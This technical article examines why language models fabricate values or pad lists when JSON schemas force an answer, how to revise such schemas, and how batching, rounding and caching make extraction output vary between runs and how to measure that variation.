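|---|---|---|
| Customer sentiment | enum | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | list with a minimum length | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | free text | 0 of 20 |

The model wrote in the quote field that no quote was available. The enum field didn't allow such a remark, so the model inferred from a high priority and three earlier contacts that the customer was "frustrated". When the ticket included the transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled every field correctly.

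A model's result on one schema is a poor guide to its result on another. Sonnet fabricated in 90% of the outputs about social media posts but in none of those about tickets. With required fields, Sonnet and Haiku both refused all 20 tickets in prose. Opus returned valid JSON in its own format, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. A program could recognise this as a refusal, although it still breaks the schema.

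*PhantomFill* uses only synthetic English items from two domains, and its models date from mid-2026 or earlier. Usman ran the GPT and Claude models through their makers' command-line programs, which may add their own instructions. The rates also apply only to documents that lack the answer. If 30 of the 200 annual reports did not state a company's ownership, a model that behaved like GPT-5.5 would invent 30 values, or 15% of the column.

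Models invent far less on real documents when they can leave fields blank. *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026) reports that the best model on a set of handwritten forms, Gemini 3.1 Pro, filled 7% of the fields that were empty on paper. Most of the other models filled no more than 15%.

### When models ignore the escape value

Usman also ran five of the open-weight models with enforced decoding, under a grammar that allowed an escape value. In 200 trials, the models never used it for the sentiment, the themes or the quote. They used it 12 times for the level of controversy, a field that adds little once the others contain an invented answer. Usman concludes that the models avoid the escape value where using it would mean giving no answer. A simpler explanation is that they do not detect the lack of evidence, since the same five models fabricated in 82% to 100% of their prose answers.

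*Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) found related behaviour in a different task. Three small Qwen3 models chose from ten software tools or answered "None", in English and in Korean. No tool was suitable for 200 of the items. Compared with unrestricted output, restricting the decoder to the ten names and "None" lowered the share of correct "None" answers in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points. It raised accuracy on the items that needed a tool. The restriction moved the models towards naming a tool, even though "None" was always available.

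These models have at most 4 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models. Still, a team should count how often its own model uses an escape value before relying on that value.

### Lists padded to a minimum length

Usman's inputs contained nothing to extract. *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) studied the more common case in which a document has some true items but fewer than the schema requires. In JSON Schema, the keyword "minItems" sets the minimum length of a list. Barali and Paudel used 558 real documents, including emails, receipts, job advertisements, medical case reports and passages from novels, and checked how many true items each contained. Eight open-weight models extracted the items, and the researchers registered their analysis plan before the full run.

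In one example, a colleague emails to ask what percentage of the recipient's time will go on a matter, in order to divide up legal costs. The email contains one request, but the schema required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B returned three entries: the request, a sentence saying that the accountants know the figure will be a guess, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". All three appear in the email, so a search of the source would find them.

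When the prompt asked for all the items and set no minimum, 34.5% of lists were longer than the true count. A minimum of three or five, stated in the prompt but not enforced, raised that share to 55.4% and added an average of 0.62 entries per list.

Three comparisons suggest that the minimum caused the padding. The minimum did not lengthen lists when the document already contained enough items. Setting a maximum instead of a minimum left the share of over-long lists almost unchanged, at 35.7%. When a model had returned exactly the right number of items without being given a count, adding a minimum led to padding in 35.2% of cases, compared with 5.0% for a maximum.

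Most of the surplus entries were grounded but wrong, like the sign-off in the email. Under a shown minimum, 46.6% of them occurred word for word in the document and would pass a source check, compared with 65.6% under an enforced minimum. The check removed nearly all invented entries, but it also rejected about a fifth of the true ones because the model had changed their wording.

Large minimums are rare. Of 9,542 public schemas examined, 7.7% required at least one entry in a list of text or records, and only 0.3% required two or more. Amazon's Bedrock supports only minimums of 0 and 1, according to AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models*. A minimum of one can still cause fabrication. On the 105 documents with no true items, models returned at least one entry in 34.9% of outputs without a minimum, 42.3% with a minimum of one shown in the prompt, and 82.4% when the decoder enforced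 it.

The study used only single pieces of text as entries, so it does not show what happens when padding requires a whole invented record. It used equal numbers of documents for each count of true items, so the results do not show how often a real pipeline receives a document with too few true items. It also tested no closed models. GPT-5.5 invented list entries for only three of Usman's 20 tickets, so closed models may pad less.

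### What the remedies cost

Barali and Paudel tested several ways to reduce padding. They measured the share of over-long lists on documents with fewer items than the requested three or five, the share of missed items on documents with at least one true item, and F1 on all documents.

| Request | Lists longer than the true count | True items missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No count | 34.5% | 17.0% | 0.53 |
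| Minimum shown in the prompt | 55.4% | 18.2% | 0.49 |
| Shown minimum, plus a line saying fewer items are fine | 31.0% | 24.3% | 0.56 |
| "Up to" three or five, in prose | 42.7% | 20.0% | 0.60 |
| Minimum enforced by the decoder | 90.1% | 8.6% | 0.50 |
| Enforced minimum, plus "N/A" as an escape value | 51.0% | 13.6% | 0.59 |

Telling the models that fewer items are fine removed the average effect of the minimum, but the models then missed about a quarter of the true items. The instruction also failed for Qwen3.5-27B, which still returned over-long lists in 42.2% of cases, compared with 23.1% when the schema had no minimum.

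Asking for "up to" a stated number of entries gave the best F1, even though it produced over-long lists more often than giving no count did. It shortened the longest lists, which cut the average number of surplus entries from 2.40 to 1.59 per output, but some short lists grew towards the stated number. A team that cares about the total number of false entries could accept this trade, but not one that needs to know how many customers a company has.

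The escape value nearly halved padding under an enforced minimum, but half the lists were still too long. Individual models differed widely from this average. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest, still padded 89.6% of its lists. Ministral 3 14B padded only 24.3%, but it missed 29.4% of the true items, up from 9.9% without the escape value.

Retrying was the worst remedy. Many software libraries check a reply against the schema and, if it fails, send it back to the model with the error message. Barali and Paudel did this once for each list that fell short of a minimum shown to the model. Among Qwen3.5-9B's short lists, the share with too many entries rose from 10.0% to 69.0%. For Kimi K3, a much larger model, the share rose from 14.0% to 78.3%. The error message repeats the requirement for more entries, so the retry turned many correct short lists into padded ones. Barali and Paudel did not test a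 retry in which they also told the model that fewer entries were acceptable.

When Qwen3.5-9B was shown a minimum count, letting it reason before answering raised its share of over-long lists from 43–47% to 81–83%. In nearly nine out of ten padded outputs, the reasoning text included a statement that the document had too few items.

The easiest fix is to leave out the minimum. Without it, a third of the lists are still too long because of ordinary extraction errors (first row of the table).

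### Why these errors can repeat exactly

The schema is the same in every run, so an answer it rules out is missing from every run. In the ownership example, "private" has a probability of 80% at temperature 1, so ten repeats would return it about eight times. Its probability is 96% at temperature 0.5, and at temperature 0 the software always selects it. A guess that had a probability of only 8% before the schema restricted the model's answers therefore counts as stable under the threshold of eight runs in ten, and a majority vote would keep it.

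When a model answers the same prompt twice, the text of a padded list can change while the list stays too long. Barali and Paudel sent 300 prompts to each model twice at temperature 0. On Bedrock, gpt-oss-120b gave identical replies to only 18.0% of the prompts, but the verdict on whether the list was too long changed for only 8.0%. For the eight models they ran on their own hardware, the verdict changed for at most 3.0%. These figures include lists that were correct both times, so they do not measure how often a padded list was padded again.

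Repeating a run will therefore not reliably reveal a fault in the schema. To find one, the team has to change the schema or give the model a document known not to contain the answer.

### Reviewing a schema

A team can review a schema before it processes any documents, then test it on a small sample.

1. **List the fields that can force a claim.** These include required enums, yes-or-no fields, numbers, dates and lists with a minimum length. Usman suggests a program that flags every required enum without an escape value.
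2. **Write a record for a document that answers nothing.** Run it through a schema validator. If no truthful record passes, the schema forces a fabrication.
3. **Choose escape values that cannot pass for data.** Feng and colleagues' prompt does the opposite. When a required value is missing, it tells the model to use the first value in the enum, 0, "false" or 1 January 1970. Under that rule, Velmark's ownership would become "listed", and nobody could tell the placeholder from a fact.
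4. **Remove minimum lengths.** Keep one only if every document is certain to contain enough items.
5. **Test with the evidence removed.** Take 40 reports that state the value, delete the sentences that contain it, and run both versions. Count the invented values in the cut reports and the escape values in the complete ones. Even if the model invents nothing in 40 trials, the true rate could be as high as 9%.
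6. **Check what happens after a failure.** The pipeline should not return a short list to the model with only the validation error. It should also save replies that break the format, because some may be truthful refusals.

The team's original schema for company records fails the second step:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "head_office": {"type": "string"},
    "ownership": {
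      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["listed", "private", "state-owned"]
    },
    "customers": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {"type": "string"},
      "minItems": 1
    }
  },
  "required": ["head_office", "ownership", "customers"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The revised version has a truthful value for every gap:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "head_office": {
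      "type": ["string", "null"],
      "description": "City as printed; null if not given"
    },
    "ownership": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["listed", "private", "state-owned", "not_stated"]
    },
    "customers": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {"type": "string"},
      "description": "All customers named; empty list if none"
    }
  },
  "required": ["head_office", "ownership", "customers"],
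  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

All three fields are still required, so omitting one is still a detectable error. The enum uses a named escape value because null is easy to get wrong in an enum. In JSON Schema, a value must satisfy both the type and the enum, so null has to appear in both. OpenAI's example of an optional enum adds null to the type but not to the list of values, so a strict validator would reject null.

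For Velmark Foods, the correct record now has null for the head office, "not_stated" for the ownership and an empty list of customers. For Brindle Dairy, it should still contain Leeds and all three customers. The team should test both companies, because a model that overuses the new values would stop fabricating entries but leave out real ones.

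## Why the same request can return different output

Even with the revised schema, the team could send the same report twice and get two different records. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces such variation to separate layers of the software. The table adapts the paper's list of these layers to an extraction pipeline.

| Source | What differs between the runs | What removes the difference |
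|---|---|---|
| Deliberate sampling | The random draw of each token | Temperature 0, or a fixed random seed |
| Rounding | The token probabilities, usually by a tiny amount | Arithmetic in a fixed order |
| Model update | The model behind an unchanged name | A dated model version, if the provider keeps one |
| Changed input | Retrieved passages, tool results or a date in the prompt | A saved copy of the exact input |

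A run with a new model or a changed input can look like a repeat, but it isn't one. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, warn that cloud providers may replace a model without changing its name, which can shift results permanently. Sampling and rounding can make even true repeats differ within the same minute.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each calculation. The order of an addition can therefore change its total. In the 64-bit arithmetic that most programming languages use:

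- (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
- 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Language models usually run on much coarser numbers. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives a sum that rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that rounds down to 1 again. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same total.

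### How server load changes the order

A server saves time by processing several users' requests together in a batch. Batch size affects how the server's graphics processor (GPU) divides the work. To add 100 numbers, for example, the GPU can keep them all on one core or split them into five groups of 20 and then add the subtotals. A large batch keeps every core busy without splitting. When the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits the sums, which changes the order in which the numbers are added.

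Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that a common explanation for varying output, that GPU cores may finish in a different order each time, is not the cause in practice. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time. A server would also return the same output if it received the same set of requests again, but users can't see or control what other users send.

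Ten repeats sent within a minute when traffic is low may all run at similar batch sizes and return the same output, but the same request may return something different when traffic is high. The team should therefore spread its repeats over the hours when the pipeline will run.

The effect of batch size can also depend on document length. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model on text sequences of several lengths. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the two highest token scores at more than half of the steps. At 512 tokens, no batch size changed it. A team that tested only at 512 tokens could wrongly conclude that its system was repeatable.

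### Near-ties between tokens

At temperature 0, a tiny change in token scores affects the output only if the top two scores are nearly equal. Suppose the scores are 12.5000 for "Leeds" and 12.4375 for "Rotterdam", which are adjacent values in BF16. If a different order of addition raises Rotterdam's score by two steps, to 12.5625, the output changes to "Rotterdam".

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared the model's choices when it processed each sequence alone and in a batch of 32. In 16-bit arithmetic, 62 of 32,640 choices changed. All 62 were among the 4.3% of steps where the top two scores differed by less than 0.05. Nothing changed when the researchers ran each sequence alone twice, so batching caused the changes.

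Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the probabilities instead of the chosen tokens. They ran each test 50 times, using four models and four kinds of processor. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The formula for turning scores into probabilities explains the difference. With two candidate tokens at temperature 1, a small change d in the gap between their scores changes the probability p of the first by approximately:

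change in p ≈ p × (1 − p) × d

If d is 0.1, a probability of 0.50 moves by about 0.025 and a probability of 0.99 by only 0.001.

Rounding has a small effect compared with deliberate sampling. If "Leeds" has a probability of 0.70 at temperature 1, rounding might move it to 0.68 or 0.72, but sampling already produces another answer in about three runs out of ten. Rounding matters most when a team has turned sampling off and expects identical output.

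Fu and colleagues suggest estimating a model's sensitivity from the token probabilities of a single run. If the provider returns these probabilities, the team could flag every entry in which the two most likely tokens were nearly tied at some point, and repeat only those requests. This would find entries that are likely to be unstable, but it would miss errors the model makes with high confidence.

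### How one token changes the rest

Once two outputs differ at one token, the text that follows can differ too. Thinking Machines Lab asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct outputs. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. The next token began Feynman's place of birth, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 outputs and "New York City" in eight. Both are true, but they would become different objects in a triple.

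Long outputs give more opportunities for a change. If each token has the same small chance f of changing, and the changes are independent, then for an output of n tokens:

share of outputs with at least one change = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

In a test on maths problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found 197 changed tokens in 256 answers averaging 119 tokens, so f was about 0.65%. The formula predicts that 54% of the answers would differ between batch sizes, and 53.8% did. A record with 25 entries might have 500 tokens. Even if f were only 0.05%, about 22% of such records would change.

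Some parts of a record are more likely to change than others. When a schema fixes the field names, most of their tokens are nearly certain, so they rarely change. Near-ties between tokens are more likely at the start of a value, at a choice between null and a value, and at the end of a list item, where the model either continues the list with a comma or closes it with a bracket.

A change to one name can affect several fields. Suppose one run on the Velmark passage gives the cheese maker's name as "Brindle Dairy" and another gives it as "Brindle". The name appears in five of the six correct triples. If a program compares the two outputs by exact text, only the triple about Ana Ruiz matches, so the runs share one of 11 distinct triples. The company register may also return no match for "Brindle", which would leave the company number blank. The facts are the same in both runs, and better alignment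 of the outputs would recover most of the agreement.

A changed boundary between records does more damage. For example, an annual report might list the customers of two subsidiaries in one table. If the model starts the second subsidiary's record one row too early, it assigns a customer, along with its contract value and region, to the wrong subsidiary. In the Italian tax pipeline, merging two legal issues into one would attach both sets of facts and citations to the same issue, though every field would still contain text from the document.

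### Effects on accuracy

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across those combinations, in percentage points, for two of the models. AIME 2024 has 30 competition maths problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

| Model and test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
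| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

The figure of 9.15 looks large partly because each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. On 500 problems, gains and losses mostly cancel out. The DeepSeek model varied more on AIME because it writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The length of that reasoning also varied by thousands of tokens. An extraction pipeline that lets the model reason first carries the same risk, even if the final record is short.

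The models are small and date from 2025 or earlier. A maths answer is either right or wrong, but an extraction score can stay the same while the entries behind it change, because a true entry lost from one report can offset a true entry gained in another.

### Caching

Many servers use prefix caching, which saves the calculations for the opening of a prompt and reuses them when another request starts with the same text. It suits the team's extraction pipeline, where all 200 requests begin with the same instructions and schema. Reusing saved calculations can also change the order in which numbers are added.

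*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect by sending requests one at a time, at temperature 0, for 80 tasks in which a model calls software tools over several turns. With the cache off, a second run reproduced every token and its probability in all ten configurations. Turning the cache on changed the output of Qwen2.5-7B in 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights, and in 82.5% with weights compressed to about four bits. This compression, called quantization, is common on local machines because it saves memory.

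The four-bit model had no more near-ties than the 16-bit model, but the cache changed the four-bit model's scores more, mainly because of the arithmetic the software uses for compressed weights. When the researchers expanded the same four-bit weights into a 16-bit file, the share of changed tasks fell to 33.4%.

Each of these tasks takes about ten requests, so the rates overstate how often an extraction that uses only one would change. On single maths questions, the cache changed the text of 3.5% of replies with 16-bit weights and 45.4% with four-bit weights. The final answers were much more stable. Among 500 questions given to the four-bit model, about 227 replies changed but only 12 switched between right and wrong, with no detectable net effect on accuracy. A knowledge base stores more of the output than a final number, so more of those changes could reach it.

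The cache also makes results depend on what the server did earlier. The program llama.cpp, which runs models on a user's own machine, keeps a second cache of whole conversations by default. Repeating the run changed the results of 31 of the 80 tasks with that cache on, but only one with it off. When the researchers restored the same cache contents before each request, every repeat was identical. A team that runs its own model can therefore restart the server before each run, process the reports in a fixed order and switch off caches it does not need.

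### Temperature, seeds and hosted models

A random seed fixes the random numbers used for sampling, but not the probabilities they are compared with. Suppose the software picks "Leeds" if the random number is below the probability of "Leeds", and the seed produces 0.7000. If rounding makes that probability 0.7002 in one run and 0.6998 in the next, the same seed gives "Leeds" in the first run and "Rotterdam" in the second. At temperature 0 the software doesn't sample, so the seed has no effect.

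Hydari and Iqbal conclude that setting a seed usually can't remove variation from a managed service's output, because the user doesn't control the service's batches, software or hardware. Joshi and colleagues report that OpenAI promised only "mostly consistent" output for a fixed seed in its 2024 documentation. OpenAI also returned a code called system_fingerprint, which helped users notice changes to the system.

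Some current models no longer offer a temperature setting. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top_p and top_k, and some values cause an error. OpenRouter instead ignores these settings for Claude Sonnet 5, so a request with temperature 0 succeeds but the setting has no effect. In 2025, Anthropic still let users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 set either temperature or top_p, but not both. People who run open-weight models on their own servers can usually set both the temperature and the seed.

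Other settings can change without anyone noticing. In Claude Fable 5.2, reasoning is always on, and an "effort" setting controls its depth. This setting defaults to high in Claude Fable 5.2 and to medium in Claude Opus 5.5. If a team relies on the default, switching between these models also changes the effort level, so the team should set the level explicitly and record it.

### What repeatable output costs

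Software can remove the effect of batch size by using batch-invariant kernels, small GPU programs that always add numbers in the same order. When Thinking Machines Lab used them, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with an 8-billion-parameter model, generating 1,000 short outputs took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

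LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for serving models. The mode uses the same method, and users have to switch it on. According to *Same Request, Different Answer*, it works with prefix caching on only two of SGLang's three options for the attention calculation. Batch-invariant kernels also don't guarantee the same result on another type of GPU or with another software version, so the team would have to keep both fixed.

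Higher numerical precision can also reduce the variation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 320 changed tokens in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32, out of 32,640 at each precision. FP32 takes about twice the memory and computation, and it doesn't guarantee identical output, since a small variation remained on MATH500.

Training can make near-ties rarer but can't eliminate them. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned a model with 0.5 billion parameters and added a penalty whenever its top two scores were too close. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the strongest penalty reduced the share of maths answers that changed with batch size from 53.8% to 38.1%, and the number of changed tokens from 197 to 128, but accuracy fell from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining changes occurred at gaps between the top two scores as wide as before, and training this way on maths did not make output more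 repeatable on programming tasks. For extraction, somewhat more repeatable output would not be worth the loss of correct answers.

### Whether determinism is the right goal

Joshi and colleagues argue that deterministic output is the wrong default because a single fixed output hides how the model's probability is spread over the possible answers. If "Leeds" has a probability of 0.51 and "Rotterdam" 0.49, a deterministic run at temperature 0 always returns "Leeds", without showing that the choice was close. They also report that tests with one output per prompt miss rare but dangerous replies. They prefer a stable distribution of answers to a single fixed answer.

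Determinism is useful because nobody can investigate a result they can't reproduce. If an auditor asks why the knowledge base lists Rotterdam as a head office, the team needs to recreate the run that produced the entry. A developer who changes one line of a prompt also needs to know that the new output came from that change. Joshi and colleagues agree that exact repeatability is extremely valuable for debugging, regression tests and some scientific audits.

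Reproducible arithmetic is compatible with measuring how much a model's answers vary, because most of the objection to determinism is to taking a single answer at temperature 0. With batch-invariant kernels, a team can sample ten outputs at temperature 1 with ten recorded seeds. The outputs show the spread of answers, and anyone with the same setup can regenerate each one. This also prevents rounding differences from adding to the measured spread, since Yuan and colleagues warn that mixing the two can exaggerate a model's uncertainty.

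With a hosted model, the team can't count on recreating a run, so it should save the exact input, raw output, model version, settings and time of every request. An auditor can then see what the model returned, even if the same request would now return something else.

A repeatable answer can still be wrong. If "Rotterdam" has the higher score, a deterministic pipeline will keep returning the wrong city until someone changes the input, the model or the settings. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times and called an answer consistent if it appeared at least nine times. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama 3.3 70B answered 98% of questions consistently, but its answers to 18% of all questions were consistently wrong. At a temperature of 1.0, that share was still 16%. For the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct,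 the same change in temperature lowered it from 22% to 7%. As in the study by Tan and colleagues, the stronger model repeated a larger share of its errors.

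## Repeating a run and comparing the outputs

The team can find out how much its pipeline varies by processing some of the 200 reports again with nothing changed and comparing the outputs. The comparison takes some care, because two outputs can contain the same fact in different words, and a small difference in wording can change the fact.

### Making the repeats

1. Send the same saved text of each report every time, without converting the PDF again.
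2. Fix the prompt, the schema, the dated model version and every setting, including the effort level.
3. Start each run in a fresh context, so that the model can't see its earlier answers. Siebers and Frantz (2026), in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, opened a new context window for each of eight runs. Soares and Wassermann (2026), in *Specific Domain Ontology Construction Using Large Language Models*, also switched off their program's caches. A cache that returns stored answers would make any pipeline look perfectly repeatable.
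4. Store the raw output of every request before a program repairs, filters or retries it, and store the final output as well.
5. Align the entries of the two outputs.
6. Calculate agreement separately for each field or relation.
7. Read a sample of the disagreements.

Siebers and Frantz recommend publishing any result with the model and prompt versions, the settings and the number of runs. An agreement score should also be reported with the rule used to align the outputs, since a different rule can double the score.

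### Four measures on two short lists

Giordano and Razniewski explain their measures with two invented lists about ancient Babylon. Run 1 returns Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar. Run 2 returns Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk. Hammurabi matches exactly, the temple's name is worded differently, and Nebuchadnezzar is missing from Run 2.

- yield = number of entries in a run
- coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the yields ÷ their mean
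- Jaccard overlap = entries in both runs ÷ entries in either run
- run-to-run F1 = 2 × entries in both runs ÷ (entries in run 1 + entries in run 2)
- share of semantic matches = the average of two shares: entries of run 1 with a close match in run 2, and entries of run 2 with a close match in run 1

To find close matches, a program turns each name into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then calculates the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Giordano and Razniewski counted two names as a match if their similarity was 0.95 or higher, as it is for "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk".

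| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation of the yield | 0.5 ÷ 2.5 | 0.20 |
| Jaccard overlap, exact names | 1 ÷ 4 | 0.25 |
| Run-to-run F1, exact names | 2 × 1 ÷ (3 + 2) | 0.40 |
| Share of semantic matches | (2/3 + 2/2) ÷ 2 | 83.3% |
| Jaccard overlap if the two temples count as one | 2 ÷ 3 | 0.67 |
| Run-to-run F1 if the two temples count as one | 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 2) | 0.80 |

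The first result uses the population standard deviation. Many spreadsheets default to the sample version, which would give 0.28. With ten runs, the two versions differ by only about 5%.

Run-to-run F1 is the F1 score from the first section with one run in place of the reference list. Swapping the runs exchanges precision and recall but leaves F1 the same. Jaccard overlap (J) and F1 contain the same information, and either can be calculated from the other:

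F1 = 2J ÷ (1 + J)

F1 is higher than Jaccard overlap for the same pair of outputs unless both scores are 0 or 1, so a pipeline with a Jaccard overlap of 0.60 is as repeatable as one with an F1 of 0.75.

With more than two runs, the usual method is to compare every pair and average the results. Ten runs make 45 pairs. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) describes averaging over the 435 pairs among 30 answers to each question. Each run belongs to many pairs, so 45 pairs carry much less information than 45 independent comparisons would.

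A field with a single value, such as a company's ownership, allows a simpler measure, the share of runs that return the most common value. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports an average share of 0.923 for 200 items with five runs each. For a yes-or-no field, five runs can't score below 0.6 on this measure, because at least three must agree. The measure also gives higher figures than comparing pairs of runs. If four runs return "private" and one returns "listed", the share is 0.8, but only six of the ten pairs agree.

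### Similar counts with different contents

Yield is the easiest measure to collect but the most misleading on its own. When Giordano and Razniewski elicited a knowledge base about Babylon ten times at temperature 0, the runs returned similar numbers of named entities (about 1,670 on average, with a coefficient of variation of 0.12), but the average Jaccard overlap between two runs was only 0.33.

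The gap was wider in a test of Google's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes a report with citations. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) sent it the same cybersecurity question ten times. Each report named 139 to 193 distinct entities, but the median Jaccard overlap between reports was 0.12 for entities and just over 0.01 for cited web addresses. The runs were not strict repeats, because each search could return different pages, and the study could not separate that effect from variation in the writing.

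Soares and Wassermann had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each build a hierarchy of concepts under "Coastal ecosystems" twice, minutes apart. GPT-3.5 returned 18 concepts and then 20, arranged differently. GPT-4 returned 62 and then 94, and the number of links between concepts rose from 72 to 133. The hierarchies varied even though the program requested each list of subconcepts repeatedly within a run and kept only subconcepts that appeared at least ten times. The runs took place in 2024 with models that are now old, and two runs per model are too few to estimate a typical difference.

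Differences in wording explain only a small part of the low overlap between runs. In the Babylon runs, 58.3% of entities had a semantic match and the Jaccard overlap was 0.33, but these figures have different denominators and can't be compared directly. By the formula above, an overlap of 0.33 means that about 50% of each list matched exactly, so matching by meaning added only about eight percentage points. In the DAX 40 runs described earlier, matching by meaning raised the share from about 68% to 69%.

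A direct count supports this reading. Of the 1,060 entities in the first Babylon run that had no exact match in the second, only 152 had a semantic match. The 0.95 threshold for a semantic match is strict, so some rewordings probably failed it. Still, Giordano and Razniewski's summary of the knowledge as "consistent but variably expressed" is too favourable given these figures.

### Aligning the entries

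*Wikontic* (Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one passage may yield "NYC, located in, USA" and another "New York City, in-country, United States". The two triples state the same fact, but exact matching finds no overlap between them.

Their system merges such names within one knowledge graph, and the same steps can align the outputs of two runs. A program first compares each name with a list of known aliases. For names without an exact match, it uses embeddings to find the ten most similar entities of the same or a broader type. A language model then decides whether any of the ten is the same entity. Relations need similar treatment, since "Nolan, directed, Inception" and "Inception, director, Nolan" state the same fact in opposite directions.

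Loose matching creates the opposite error. If one run gives a company's net cash as SEK 27.1 billion and the next gives SEK 27.2 billion, the embeddings of the two sentences will be almost identical. The same may be true of "Velmark acquired Brindle" and "Brindle acquired Velmark". A program that accepts either pair as a match will report that the runs agree, even though the extracted fact changed.

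Scores that compare whole texts have this weakness too. According to *Structure-BiEval* (2026), the common text-overlap scores BLEU and ROUGE are insensitive to numerical precision but penalise a harmless change in the order of JSON fields. The paper's framework scores content and structure separately, because a record can contain all the right values and still have an address at the wrong level of the hierarchy.

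Average similarity is even less informative than a count of matches. The two Babylon lists have an average cosine similarity of 0.83, although one of them is missing a king. When Giordano and Razniewski compared runs on deliberately unrelated topics, the average similarity was still 0.44, while the share of semantic matches was correctly 0%.

The team can use the same control by aligning the outputs for two unrelated companies, where nearly every match will be false. It should then check about a hundred ordinary matches and non-matches by hand, mostly those close to the threshold. The alignment should also use each entry only once. Otherwise, "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk" in one run can both match a single entry in the other.

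If a language model does the alignment, its own variation affects the score. Pykälä and Kaski ran their alignment three times and took a vote, but they did not fully audit the results. Spot checks found inconsistencies, for example in whether two versions of one AI model counted as the same entity. It is safest to align identifiers, amounts and dates by fixed rules and leave only names and descriptions to a model.

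### Agreement by field

A single agreement score for a whole record depends heavily on which parts have to match. If the subject, relation and object of a triple each agree in 90% of cases, independently of one another, the whole triple agrees in only 73% (0.9³). In the Deep Research test, the median overlap for entity-source pairs was 0.0073, lower than for entities or sources alone.

Some kinds of entry also vary much more than others. The Deep Research reports agreed most on countries and hacker groups, which come from short, well-known lists, and almost never on security products or attack techniques. Pykälä and Kaski kept a running count of the distinct entities across the reports, and for most kinds it was still rising steadily at the tenth report.

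Siebers and Frantz found a similar pattern in extraction. They asked DeepSeek-V3 the same 44 questions eight times, all about the data behind one published simulation study, and measured the average cosine similarity between answers.

| Type of question | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Factual (one question, asking for the publication reference) | 0.921 |
| Descriptive, such as which data the study used | 0.750 |
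| Evaluative, such as how good the reporting is | 0.586 |
| Explanatory, such as why the researchers chose those data | 0.551 |
| All 44 questions | 0.664 |

Average similarity differed little between pairs of runs, ranging from 0.631 to 0.700, so no single run was unusual. Most of the variation was between questions. A team that saw only the overall average of 0.664 might distrust the publication reference, which was nearly identical every time, and trust the explanations too much.

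These results all come from one paper and one model, and the answers were free text of up to 100 words. Siebers and Frantz warn that cosine similarity measures shared topics rather than correctness. A similarity of 0.664 is therefore not comparable with an F1 of 66.4%. For the company reports, the equivalent step is to calculate a separate F1 for each of the relations "acquired", "has head office in", "supplies" and "is chief executive of".

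### A second run of the Italian tax pipeline

The most useful replication for someone who runs an extraction pipeline is by Piccioli and colleagues. They had validated their extraction of legal issues and citations on a single run over 50 tax judgments. They then reran the extraction on those judgments with the same prompts, model version, zero temperature and fixed seed. A tax-law expert matched the issues from the two runs by content, then matched the legal references within each pair of issues.

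| | First run | Second run | In both | Run-to-run F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal issues | 78 | 83 | 63 | 78.3% |
| References within the 63 shared issues | 233 | 259 | about 180 | 73.2% |

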